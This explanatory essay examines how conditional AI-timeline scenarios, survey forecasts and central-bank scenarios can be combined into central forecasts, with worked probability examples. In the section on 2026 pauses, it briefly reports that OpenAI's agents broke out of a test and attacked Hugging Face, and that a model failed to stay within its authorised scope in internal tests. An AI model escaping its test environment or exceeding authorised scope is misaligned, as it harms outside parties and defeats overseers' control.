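| Chip shortage | 1.5 | 10.6 months | 3 years |
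| Weak demand | 1.0 | 13.2 months | 3.7 years |
| Treaty that also restricts algorithms | 0.5 | 17.6 months | 5 years |

The ranking could change. If demand collapsed, companies might move the chips that had been serving customers to research, and a treaty that did not restrict algorithms might resemble a chip shortage. Weak demand, like a pause, can also be evidence. If customers stop paying because the systems don't do the work, the forecaster may have overestimated what AI can do today and should lower the forecast's starting point.

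The three slowdowns also end differently. When new chip factories open, companies that have been waiting can buy at once, so compute may return to its old path. After a fall in demand, companies would have less money to catch up. If a treaty collapses, each country may have a reason to go faster than before.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced Plan A, a long scenario in which a treaty between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a conditional forecast of what would follow if the US government took their advice.

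In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner proposes a deal to China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish what they do in training and research, while conversations with customers stay private. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

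Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit.

| Step | Assumed or derived | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Assumed | The median of Thomas Larsen, who led the project |
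| The US government proposes the deal and sticks to the plan | Assumed | It takes the authors' advice |
| China accepts | Derived | It is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it, and it shares some American fears |
| Inspectors locate 98.5% of existing chips | Derived | Large data centres are hard to hide, and chip makers have customer records |
| A secret project with the other 1.5% needs more than a decade to become decisive | Derived | The authors' calculation, which limits how long the slowdown can safely last |
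| Expert-level AI systems solve alignment by about 2040 | Partly assumed | Kokotajlo thinks it probable if governments carry out the plan really well |
| Superintelligence follows soon after | Chosen for the story | Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 |

The ten-year delay is therefore the difference between an assumed date and a date chosen partly to suit the narrative. The stated reasoning supports a less precise claim, that a slowdown should last long enough to solve alignment and end before the agreement breaks down or secret projects catch up.

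In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that he expects superintelligence before 2030, and that the group wanted its scenarios to have different default dates because it was uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising another interview, put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. On that view, there is an even chance that full automation happens before a president elected in 2028 takes office, in which case it would be too late for the deal as written. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario should perhaps have included serious domestic regulation before the deal.

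#### The objection that the politics are assumed

Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale". The strongest criticism comes from Friedman, who argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test of a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. Being able to detect cheating doesn't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement. Friedman adds that much of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, though the scenario has it working worldwide within about three years.

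Kokotajlo's defence is that many plans fail when someone works through them in detail, even if governments are willing to adopt them. Assuming that the US government agrees is a reasonable way to test for such failures. The Congressional Budget Office does something similar when it estimates what a bill would do without considering whether Congress will pass it.

The defence is weaker once the deal begins, because whether the United States and China keep to it for ten years depends on the same politics that the authors set aside at the start. According to Friedman, their own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within that time. On that estimate, even if both countries sign, the deal has only about an even chance of lasting until the end of the 2030s.

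A failed deal could also lead to a faster race than no deal, because the stock of chips keeps growing while the deal lasts. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. Work that would take a year when the deal begins would then take about four months with ten times the compute, or five weeks with a hundred times. To prevent this, the plan has both sides place new data centres where the other can destroy them if the agreement breaks down. Friedman objects that this could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm. Kokotajlo considers the arrangement a fail-safe that the plan could do without, but at greater risk.

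Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the probability of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%, while Friedman reports estimates of 3% to 15% from individual authors. The phrase "or something like it" covers more than Plan A itself, which may explain some of the gap, and Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by August. The plan is unlikely on either range, so 2040 should not be read as the group's expected date.

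News that the two governments had signed would also be an observed event. In the scenario, they act after several alarming demonstrations of what AI can do. If that happened in reality, a reader should first consider whether superintelligence had been closer than expected, and then add the delay.

#### Limiting chips or limiting algorithms

Plan A lets compute grow but holds back algorithmic progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that openly published research might lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would miss. One reply, apparently from an author, was that the plan is meant to slow algorithmic progress. Another was that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

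Another commenter proposed the reverse, restricting chips severely and letting algorithms advance, which he thought could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The two treaties would produce opposite compute paths, yet both could cause a delay of a decade or more. A forecast that assumes only "a treaty" therefore leaves the compute path undetermined, and one that assumes only slow compute growth would exclude Plan A.

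### The pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project's August dates for Automated Coder assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. That month, the leading companies were holding back some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in some riskier training.

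The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Taken literally, the August condition became false almost immediately, but it held if it rules out only government intervention. The group's November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", still held despite the two-week pause. Whether an open-ended pause is substantial depends on its length, and the condition sets no limit.

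The Automated Coder milestone depends on what a company's own AI systems can do, so a company could reach it with a model it never releases to the public. Shelving a release loses revenue, but it may also leave more chips for research. The training pauses slow progress more directly, though two weeks is short compared with Kokotajlo's range of dates, which spans more than three years.

These pauses were observed, and the companies made them because they were alarmed by what their systems had done. In the worked example, news of a pause raises the chance of being in a fast world from 50% to 86%. A forecaster who had doubted that AI agents were so capable could therefore reasonably move a predicted date earlier after hearing that a company had stopped training for two weeks. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October is consistent with this, although Anthropic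 paused only part of its work.

### Forecasts that change the policy they assume

The AI Futures Project hopes publishing Plan A will make the policy it assumes more likely. Alexander wants politicians to have a plausible plan ready when a crisis comes. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, but he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. The project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, had millions of readers, including the US vice president, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

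After Plan A came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the timing doesn't show that the scenario had any influence. The attack on Hugging Face in the same month gave employees another reason to sign.

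A central forecast that influences policy can make itself wrong. Take the worked example's figures for an imposed policy: 50% without a pause and 25% with one. Suppose the chance that the government imposes a pause equals whatever chance of the milestone the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 50%, a pause becomes 50% likely and the true chance falls to 37.5%. Only one number, q, is still correct after the government has read it:

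q = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.25q

The solution is q = 0.4. The forecaster has to predict the government's reaction as well as the technology to find it, much as a central bank using market prices has to predict how investors will interpret its forecast.

Sometimes any single number the forecaster publishes will be wrong, because the government reacts to it. Suppose the government pauses if the published chance is above 30%, and not otherwise. If she publishes a number above 30%, the government pauses and the chance falls to 25%. If she publishes 30% or less, it doesn't pause and the chance is 50%.

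A forecaster can keep a policy response from making her prediction wrong by publishing two conditional forecasts, such as a 50% chance by 2029 without a pause and a 25% chance with one. Both remain correct whichever policy the government chooses. But if the no-pause forecast persuades investors to pay for more chips, the chance without a pause rises above 50%. To guard against that, the forecast also has to state the compute path it assumes.

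## Combining conditional forecasts into a central one

A government deciding whether to pause AI can work with two forecasts, one for each choice. A pension fund needs a single chance that the milestone arrives. To get it, multiply the chance in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and add up the results:

P(Y) = P(Y | S₁) · P(S₁) + P(Y | S₂) · P(S₂) + … + P(Y | Sₙ) · P(Sₙ)

Y is the event and S₁ to Sₙ are the scenarios. With two scenarios, a clear motorway and a jammed one, this is the equation from the first section. It works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

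### A worked example

A forecaster considers three scenarios for AI development and estimates the chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2029. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2029 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| Compute shortage | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Negotiated pause | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
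| Total | 100% | | 50.5% |

If her headline is "65%, assuming no slowdown", a reader who misses the condition overestimates the chance by 14.5 percentage points. Although no slowdown is the most likely scenario, a forecast that assumes it is a poor substitute for the central forecast because the milestone is less likely in both alternatives.

A compute shortage and a pause could also happen together, so she has to decide in advance which scenario such a world belongs to. She might define the third scenario as any negotiated pause and the second as a shortage without one. The first scenario then has to cover everything else, including worlds in which investors lose interest or a company voluntarily stops training. A forecast that assumes everybody goes as fast as technically possible would be too high for that scenario.

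The chances in the third column must also be conditional on observing each scenario, not on imposing it. In the previous section's 1,000 possible worlds, 35% had a pause and the milestone arrived in 37.5% of all worlds. The milestone's chance was 25% if a government imposed a pause in every world and 50% if a government prevented one in every world. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 41%, which is too high because the pauses that occurred were mostly in fast worlds, where they stopped the milestone more often.

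### Why averaging the medians goes wrong

In the same example, let the median date be the end of 2028 with no slowdown, the end of 2030 with a shortage and the end of 2040 with a pause. Applying the weights to these dates gives

0.60 × 2028 + 0.25 × 2030 + 0.15 × 2040 = 2030.3

or about April 2031. But the central chance already reaches 50.5% by the end of 2029, so the combined median is about then, almost 16 months earlier.

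| By the end of | No slowdown | Compute shortage | Negotiated pause | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 37% |
| 2029 | 65% | 40% | 10% | 50.5% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 15% | 60% |
| 2035 | 90% | 75% | 35% | 78% |
| 2040 | 95% | 85% | 50% | 86% |

If the median with a pause moved from 2040 to 2100, the average of the medians would move nine years later, to April 2040. The combined median would stay the same as long as the chances up to 2029 didn't change.

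A weighted average of the scenarios' means gives the right combined mean, provided every scenario has one. To find the combined median, a forecaster has to average the chances for each year with the same weights, as in the last column, and see when the total passes 50%. Readers can do this themselves only if the publisher gives the scenarios' year-by-year chances, not just their medians.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050

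The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

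The Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050. The heading above these results mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which most people would read as a 50% chance by 2050. In fact the date describes only the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. In the other 20%, the chance of arrival by 2050 is zero:

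P(AGI by 2050) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057, so the heading's date is about seven years too early for an unconditional median. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median of 2047 implies an overall chance of about 40% by then.

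These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Imagine three panellists:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances is 30%. If the same answers were paired differently, that median could be as high as 47.5%. The Institute could avoid the approximation introduced by multiplying medians if it multiplied each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

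### A survey with weights and conditional forecasts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected every number the rule requires. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability of each of three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Respondents also forecast the economy both in each scenario and unconditionally.

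In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. These descriptions don't cover every outcome, since progress might stall below the slow scenario, or AI might become excellent at research while robots stay clumsy. Karger and colleagues therefore asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. Every possible world then belongs to one scenario, as the rule requires. But the slow scenario then includes a complete standstill, so a forecast of economic growth under it must allow for one.

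Asking people to predict a panel's judgement can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel behind the 2050 date, after a critic identified an error involving this kind of question. Someone who expects 20% of a panel to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that a majority will, so the 20% can't be used to weight the rapid scenario.

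On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029 overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. If these figures combined exactly, average growth in the other two scenarios would be

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 ≈ 2.4%

They don't combine exactly, for the same reason that the panel's medians don't, but the calculation shows that the weights matter little here. Doubling the weight on the rapid scenario, at the expense of the other two, would raise the overall forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI at different times. The weights matter more in the milestone example, where moving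 ten percentage points of probability from no slowdown to a pause lowers the central chance by 5.5 points.

The researchers also checked each person's answers for consistency. The scenario probabilities had to add up to one, and the conditional forecasts had to be compatible with the unconditional one. For example, someone who expects growth of at least 2% in every scenario can't expect 1.5% overall. Respondents could change answers that failed a check. A forecaster who publishes both kinds of forecast can check her own numbers the same way.

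The rule doesn't settle how to combine different people's forecasts, because exactly one scenario will happen but several forecasters can be partly right. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of the respondents' answers. They also averaged the respondents' full probability distributions, which treats each person like a scenario and so includes the disagreement between them. The economists' 90th percentile for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario was 5.5% using medians and 6.4% using the averaged distributions.

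### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave none of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. The IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100, and policymakers need to know how likely the top of such a range is. Schneider thought that if the experts gave no probabilities, readers who knew less would supply their own.

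Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, but the twenty-first century can't be repeated. Emissions also depend on a long chain of human choices, each shaped by earlier ones. In their view, the scenarios were "what if" exercises, and assigning them probabilities would mean claiming knowledge that nobody had.

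The argument about repetition isn't convincing. An election also happens only once, yet forecasters give probabilities for elections, and anyone can check over many elections whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The argument about choices is better. The probability that a carbon tax will be introduced is no use to the minister deciding whether to introduce it, although it is useful to a company planning a power station.

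Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because a scenario that specifies emissions for every year has practically no chance of coming true exactly. Only a range of similar futures can have a useful probability, so the authors would first have to define how far each range extends.

Schneider's worry about readers looks justified in the milestone example. A reader who sees three scenarios without weights may treat them as equally likely, which gives a chance of (65 + 40 + 10) / 3 ≈ 38%, well below 50.5%. If the publisher had split the pause into two scenarios, a treaty and a deal between companies, each with a 10% chance of the milestone, equal weights would give 31%, seven points lower.

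Publishers of AI scenarios have mostly sided with Grübler and Nakicenovic. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios for advanced AI but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. Weighting the scenarios afterwards would be difficult because they don't cover every possibility. The Centre began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it left out a world with powerful, publicly available models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That world still has some probability, so the weights of the remaining scenarios must add up to less than 100%.

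The AI Futures Project considers a forecast without slowdowns more informative than one that tries to weight them. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does use rough weights elsewhere. It combines three methods of estimating when Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons, and each forecaster chose their own weights. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least six months.

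Leaving out the slowdown makes other people's forecasts hard to compare with the group's. *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi's response to the group's November update, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Zvi adds that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments limited progress, but gives no probability for that. He and the group may disagree about the technology, or he may already have allowed for some chance of a slowdown.

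### The UK government's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, which it groups by how fast AI advances.

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and outperforms them in some fields | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
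| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Estimating the scenarios' likelihoods was outside the scope of the work. The Office also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. In Augmented Growth, for example, people stay involved in most tasks, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces them. If employers keep people involved until 2028 and then replace them, both scenarios will have partly come true. A reader could reasonably assign a 50% chance to seeing much of the first and 40% to seeing much of the second, for a total of 150% across all five. Scaling these probabilities down to total 100% wouldn't help, because the scaled figures wouldn't show how much the scenarios overlap.

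The five scenarios also leave out most of what could happen. The Office varied six uncertainties, including how widely people adopt AI and how far countries cooperate, each on a scale from 1 to 5. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, though many would make no sense. For the original set in 2023, experts voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing policies, which is the Office's aim, but the resulting set doesn't cover the likely futures.

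The three trajectories are a better starting point, because AI will have only one level of capability at the end of 2030. A best-match question like Karger and colleagues' could handle outcomes that fall between the levels. But a reader who gives "continued" 60% still doesn't have a forecast for jobs, because that trajectory includes both Augmented Growth, in which labour markets adapt, and Transformation Economy, in which many people lose their jobs. She would have to redefine the two scenarios so that they don't overlap, then divide the 60% between them.

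Even then, the weighted total would be a baseline for Britain, like the CBO's forecast under current law, rather than a central forecast. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can use them to test their own policies.

### What a publisher can offer without choosing weights

A publisher who doesn't want to choose weights can show how much the central chance depends on them. If the scenarios cover every possibility, the central chance is between the lowest and highest conditional chances, which are 10% and 65% in the milestone example. Ranking the scenarios by likelihood narrows this range. If the no-slowdown scenario is at least as likely as a shortage, and a shortage is at least as likely as a pause, the central chance is at least 38%, the figure for equal weights. Such a ranking would be a modest form of the probabilistic guidance that Taylor wants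 alongside a central bank's scenarios.

The publisher can also vary one weight at a time. Let p be the probability of a pause, and divide the rest between no slowdown and a shortage in the original ratio of 60 to 25. Then

P(milestone by the end of 2029) ≈ 0.576 − 0.476p

The chance of reaching the milestone is 55% if p is 5% and 43% if p is 30%. It exceeds 50% only if p is below about 16%, so a reader who wants to know whether the milestone is more likely than not only needs to judge whether p is above or below that value.

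Readers can also take weights from a survey if its scenarios match those in the forecast. The economists' 14% for rapid progress would be the wrong weight for the UK's Take-Off scenario. Rapid progress requires both capable robots and AI that is as cheap and reliable as people, whereas Take-Off requires AI to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A publisher can also attach measurable quantities to the scenarios, as the Centre for Future Generations did with the compute used in the largest training run. The Centre assumes that this compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenarios where AI reaches a plateau and 3.5-fold where AI takes off, with growth slowing over time in both. Even without the slowing, the largest run would use more than five times as much compute in the take-off scenarios as in the plateau ones after five years. Readers can compare these paths with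 actual training runs and adjust the weight they give each scenario. But the Centre warns that compute and capability needn't move together, so fast growth in compute is only weak evidence that the take-off scenario is coming true.

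## Publishing scenarios with or without a central forecast

A publisher with several scenarios also has to decide whether to include a central forecast. The Bank of England published one in February 2026, left it out in April and brought it back in July. War in the Middle East began between the February and April reports, so readers can compare how the Bank covered the same energy shock without a central forecast and then with one.

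### What Bernanke recommended

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, as had those of other central banks. He was more critical of how heavily the Bank relied on a single central forecast to explain its decisions, when its rate-setting committee didn't necessarily share the forecast's assumptions.

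He advised the Bank to emphasise the central forecast less and publish scenarios alongside it. The committee would pick whichever scenarios best explained its latest decision, so the scenarios could change between reports. A scenario might compare different interest-rate paths, show the effects of a risk such as higher energy prices, or test what happens if the committee is wrong about how the economy works.

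Bernanke also wanted to abolish the Bank's fan charts, which surround a forecast line with bands showing the range of likely outcomes. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, for instance by publishing its past forecast errors. Taylor defends them, arguing that they reminded readers that any single forecast is uncertain and could show when the risks lay mostly on one side. He blames their poor reputation on mistakes in the central forecasts and in how far the fans were skewed, and on the Bank's habit of mixing statistics with judgement.

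The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review, but some outsiders had doubts. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the asset manager T. Rowe Price warned that using scenarios to guide investors about interest rates might raise UK risk premia. Bernanke urged the Bank to repair its software and models first, because they limited the scenarios staff could produce.

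### Three scenarios and no central forecast

In February 2026 the Bank roughly followed Bernanke's suggestion. It published a central projection, in which inflation fell to about 2% in the spring and stayed near there, and updated two risk scenarios from its previous report. Then the war disrupted energy supplies. Oil rose from $64 a barrel before the February report to an average of $100 in the weeks before the April report, and inflation reached 3.3% in March.

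In April the Bank of England published scenarios A, B and C, "without any one being designated as a central projection". They differ mainly in energy prices and second-round effects. Higher oil prices directly raise the price of petrol and indirectly raise the price of anything that takes energy to make or move. Second-round effects follow when people expect higher inflation and so demand higher pay, and firms raise prices to cover it. A central bank can't lower the world price of oil, so it usually tolerates the direct effects and acts against the second-round ones.

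| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel: peak, then mid-2029 | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Gas price in pence per therm: peak, then mid-2029 | 114, about 60 | 114, 86 | 211, 104 |
| Household spending | Falls more than usual, as people save | Responds as in the past | Responds as in the past |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
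| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Peak unemployment | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

In Scenario A, demand is so weak that workers can't win higher pay and firms can't charge more. In Scenario B, short-term inflation expectations rise, and annual wage growth reaches 3.5% in early 2027. In Scenario C, people also come to expect higher inflation in the long run, and wage growth reaches 4.6%. To produce this, staff adjusted the Bank's main model so that people's recent experience of high inflation had more influence on wages and prices.

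All three scenarios assume the interest rate path implied by market prices in April, which peaks at 4.2% in 2027. Staff separately applied simple policy rules, formulas that set the interest rate according to inflation and spare capacity in the economy. Almost all the rules gave higher rates than they had for the February projection. The market path had risen by about 0.55 percentage points on average since then, which was within the range of increases the rules gave for Scenario B. The increases for A were somewhat smaller. For C, most rules gave rates well above the market path, and in one staff simulation the Bank's rate rose from 3.75% to about 5.25% by early 2027.

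The 2.6% in the last column is therefore not the inflation that the Bank would expect if C's energy prices came about, because it also assumes that the committee lets rates follow a path that is too low for Scenario C by the staff's calculations. With higher rates, inflation would peak lower and return towards 2% sooner, but there would be more slack in the economy and a greater risk of recession.

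### Was uncertainty a good reason to leave the forecast out?

The Bank explained that nobody knew how long the war would last, how badly it would disrupt energy supplies or how the British economy would respond. It added that inflation had recently been hard to forecast during large cost shocks, and that Bernanke had emphasised the value of alternative scenarios. But he had recommended publishing them alongside the central forecast, and even a very uncertain forecast has a median. In July the Bank published a central projection, although the oil price had ranged from $70 to well above $110 since the war began.

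A better reason to leave out a central forecast is that the likely outcomes form two separate groups. Suppose peace would bring inflation of 2% next year, a longer war would bring 6%, and the two are equally likely. Nobody would then expect the average, 4%. The Bank of Canada was closer to this case in April 2025, when it couldn't predict American tariffs and published two scenarios without a central forecast. In one, negotiations removed most of the tariffs and inflation stayed near 2%. In the other, a long trade war caused a recession and pushed inflation above 3% for a time. The Bank of England's April scenarios don't form two similarly likely groups, because A and B are close together and C is an extreme case.

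The Bank of England had left out its central projection once before in recent memory. In May 2020, it replaced the projection and its fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. Taylor regards that scenario as effectively a central projection, because it was the only scenario and was based on the committee's best guess. None of the three scenarios of April 2026 was a best guess in this sense.

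Even in April, the Bank of England had a central forecast for the next six months. Staff published a single projection of inflation, which was 3.3% for the third quarter and agreed with scenarios A and B but not with C. When inflation in June was 2.6%, the Bank could report that this was 0.4 points below what it had expected in April.

### How the committee and investors used the scenarios

The committee voted eight to one in April to leave its rate at 3.75%. It judged that the weak economy would probably limit second-round effects, which put its expectations nearer to scenarios A and B than to scenario C. Members explained individually in the minutes how they were taking the scenarios into account.

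By late June, two members were using scenarios that the Bank hadn't published in April. Megan Greene combined the energy prices in Scenario B with wage and price pressures as persistent, relative to the size of the shock, as those in Scenario C. Her Scenario M has a more worrying path for inflation than B. Taylor added a milder scenario, T, and attached a different policy to each. In T he would resume cutting rates towards 3%, and in A he might cut further. He thought the Bank would face much harder choices if energy prices rose far above the market path. Since he didn't yet know which case applied, he favoured leaving the rate unchanged.

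Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records that investors cut the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6, and the chance they gave a June rise from 70% to around 60%. The Bank also announced its vote and warned about weak growth on the same day, so these changes don't show how investors reacted to the missing central forecast.

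A survey by the Bank is more informative because it asked investors where they thought the rate would be at the end of 2026 in each of the three scenarios. Taylor says their answers resembled the rates he would expect, and concludes that investors understood how the Bank would respond to different events. A question about a single central forecast couldn't have tested that understanding.

Others used the scenarios to say where the economy already was. In July an analyst quoted in LiveSquawk's *BoE Set To Hold Rates As Markets Focus On Vote Split* placed it "in Scenario B". But A and B assume identical energy prices for the first six months, and their inflation paths are nearly the same until the end of 2026, so three months of data could hardly distinguish them. Taylor had reported in June that the two scenarios were close when updated with newer energy prices.

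### Does every scenario need a baseline?

Taylor argues that the central forecast exists even when the Bank doesn't publish it, because every scenario is a departure from it. He writes a forecast as F = f(D; M), where D stands for the data that go into the model, such as energy prices, and M for the model's own settings, such as how strongly wages respond to inflation. A small change in either one changes the forecast:

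dF = f_D · dD + f_M · dM

Here f_D is how much the forecast changes per unit change in the data, and f_M is how much it changes per unit change in the model. A scenario specifies dD, dM or both, and stating either change requires stating the baseline it is measured from.

To show what the Bank had left out, Taylor reconstructed the usual central forecast and called it Scenario T, for "traditional". It takes energy prices and interest rates from the markets, as the Bank normally does, and makes the same judgement about second-round effects as recent central forecasts. Its inflation path falls between those of A and B. He then arranged the scenarios in a table:

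| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual judgement | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market path | A | T | |
| Higher for longer | | B | M |
| Much higher | | | C |

Under the equation, a scenario needs a starting point, but not necessarily a likely one. The CBO's baseline, for example, is useful although it is unlikely to come true. In April, the Bank likewise compared interest rates in its scenarios with those for the February projection, which the war had already made outdated. Taylor argues separately for publishing the most likely path, because markets and commentators will supply their own central view if a central bank doesn't provide one. Schneider made much the same argument about climate scenarios without probabilities.

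Scenario T shows that the Bank could have published a central forecast, since it needed only market prices and a judgement that staff had made many times. However, most of the committee might not have endorsed it in April.

### Changing two assumptions at once

In Taylor's table, going from A to B to C means moving down and to the right at the same time, so the published scenarios don't show how much of the extra inflation comes from higher energy prices and how much from wages and prices responding more strongly.

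The April figures give a partial answer for A and B. In the second quarter of 2028, inflation is 1.5% in A and 2.0% in B. Energy bills and petrol directly account for 0.2 points of this gap, and second-round effects add about 0.2 points during the second year. The rest includes the indirect effects of energy and the unusual caution of A's households, which is a third difference between the scenarios.

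Bank staff made rough calculations for all nine cells. During the first year, the size of the energy shock explains most of the differences between the paths, but the strength of second-round effects matters much more in the second and third years. Early inflation figures can therefore help a reader choose a row of the table, but choosing a column requires watching wages and expectations for signs that second-round effects are building.

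Taylor acknowledges a drawback to filling in every cell. A large energy shock may cause strong second-round effects, and the Bank also thinks these effects grow with the size and length of the shock. If so, much higher energy prices with no wage response would be implausible, and publishing only the diagonal would be right. The other cells would still help readers understand the model.

### Numbers, labels and probabilities

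Taylor also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people tend to treat the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as central. Scenario B was especially easy to misread this way because it was the middle of three and its inflation ended exactly at the 2% target. But the usual central forecast, Scenario T, had lower inflation than B, so a reader who treated B as central would have expected inflation to be somewhat more persistent than the Bank's normal method implied.

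Taylor suggests varying the number of scenarios and giving readers some idea of how likely different outcomes are. The Bank already had some information about likelihood. Staff set energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of the range implied by options, contracts whose prices reflect how likely investors think large movements are. Investors therefore saw about a 5% chance of even higher energy prices. This figure shows that C is much further from the middle than A is, but it is not the probability of C, which also requires strong second-round effects.

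### The central projection returns

In July the Bank again published a central projection, along with a milder scenario and an adverse one. All three assume the same market interest rates.

| | Milder | Central | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average energy prices, compared with central | Oil about 3% lower, gas 6% lower | Market path | Oil about 30% higher, gas 60% higher |
| Second-round effects | None | Moderate | Strong and persistent |
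| Inflation, third quarter of 2027 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
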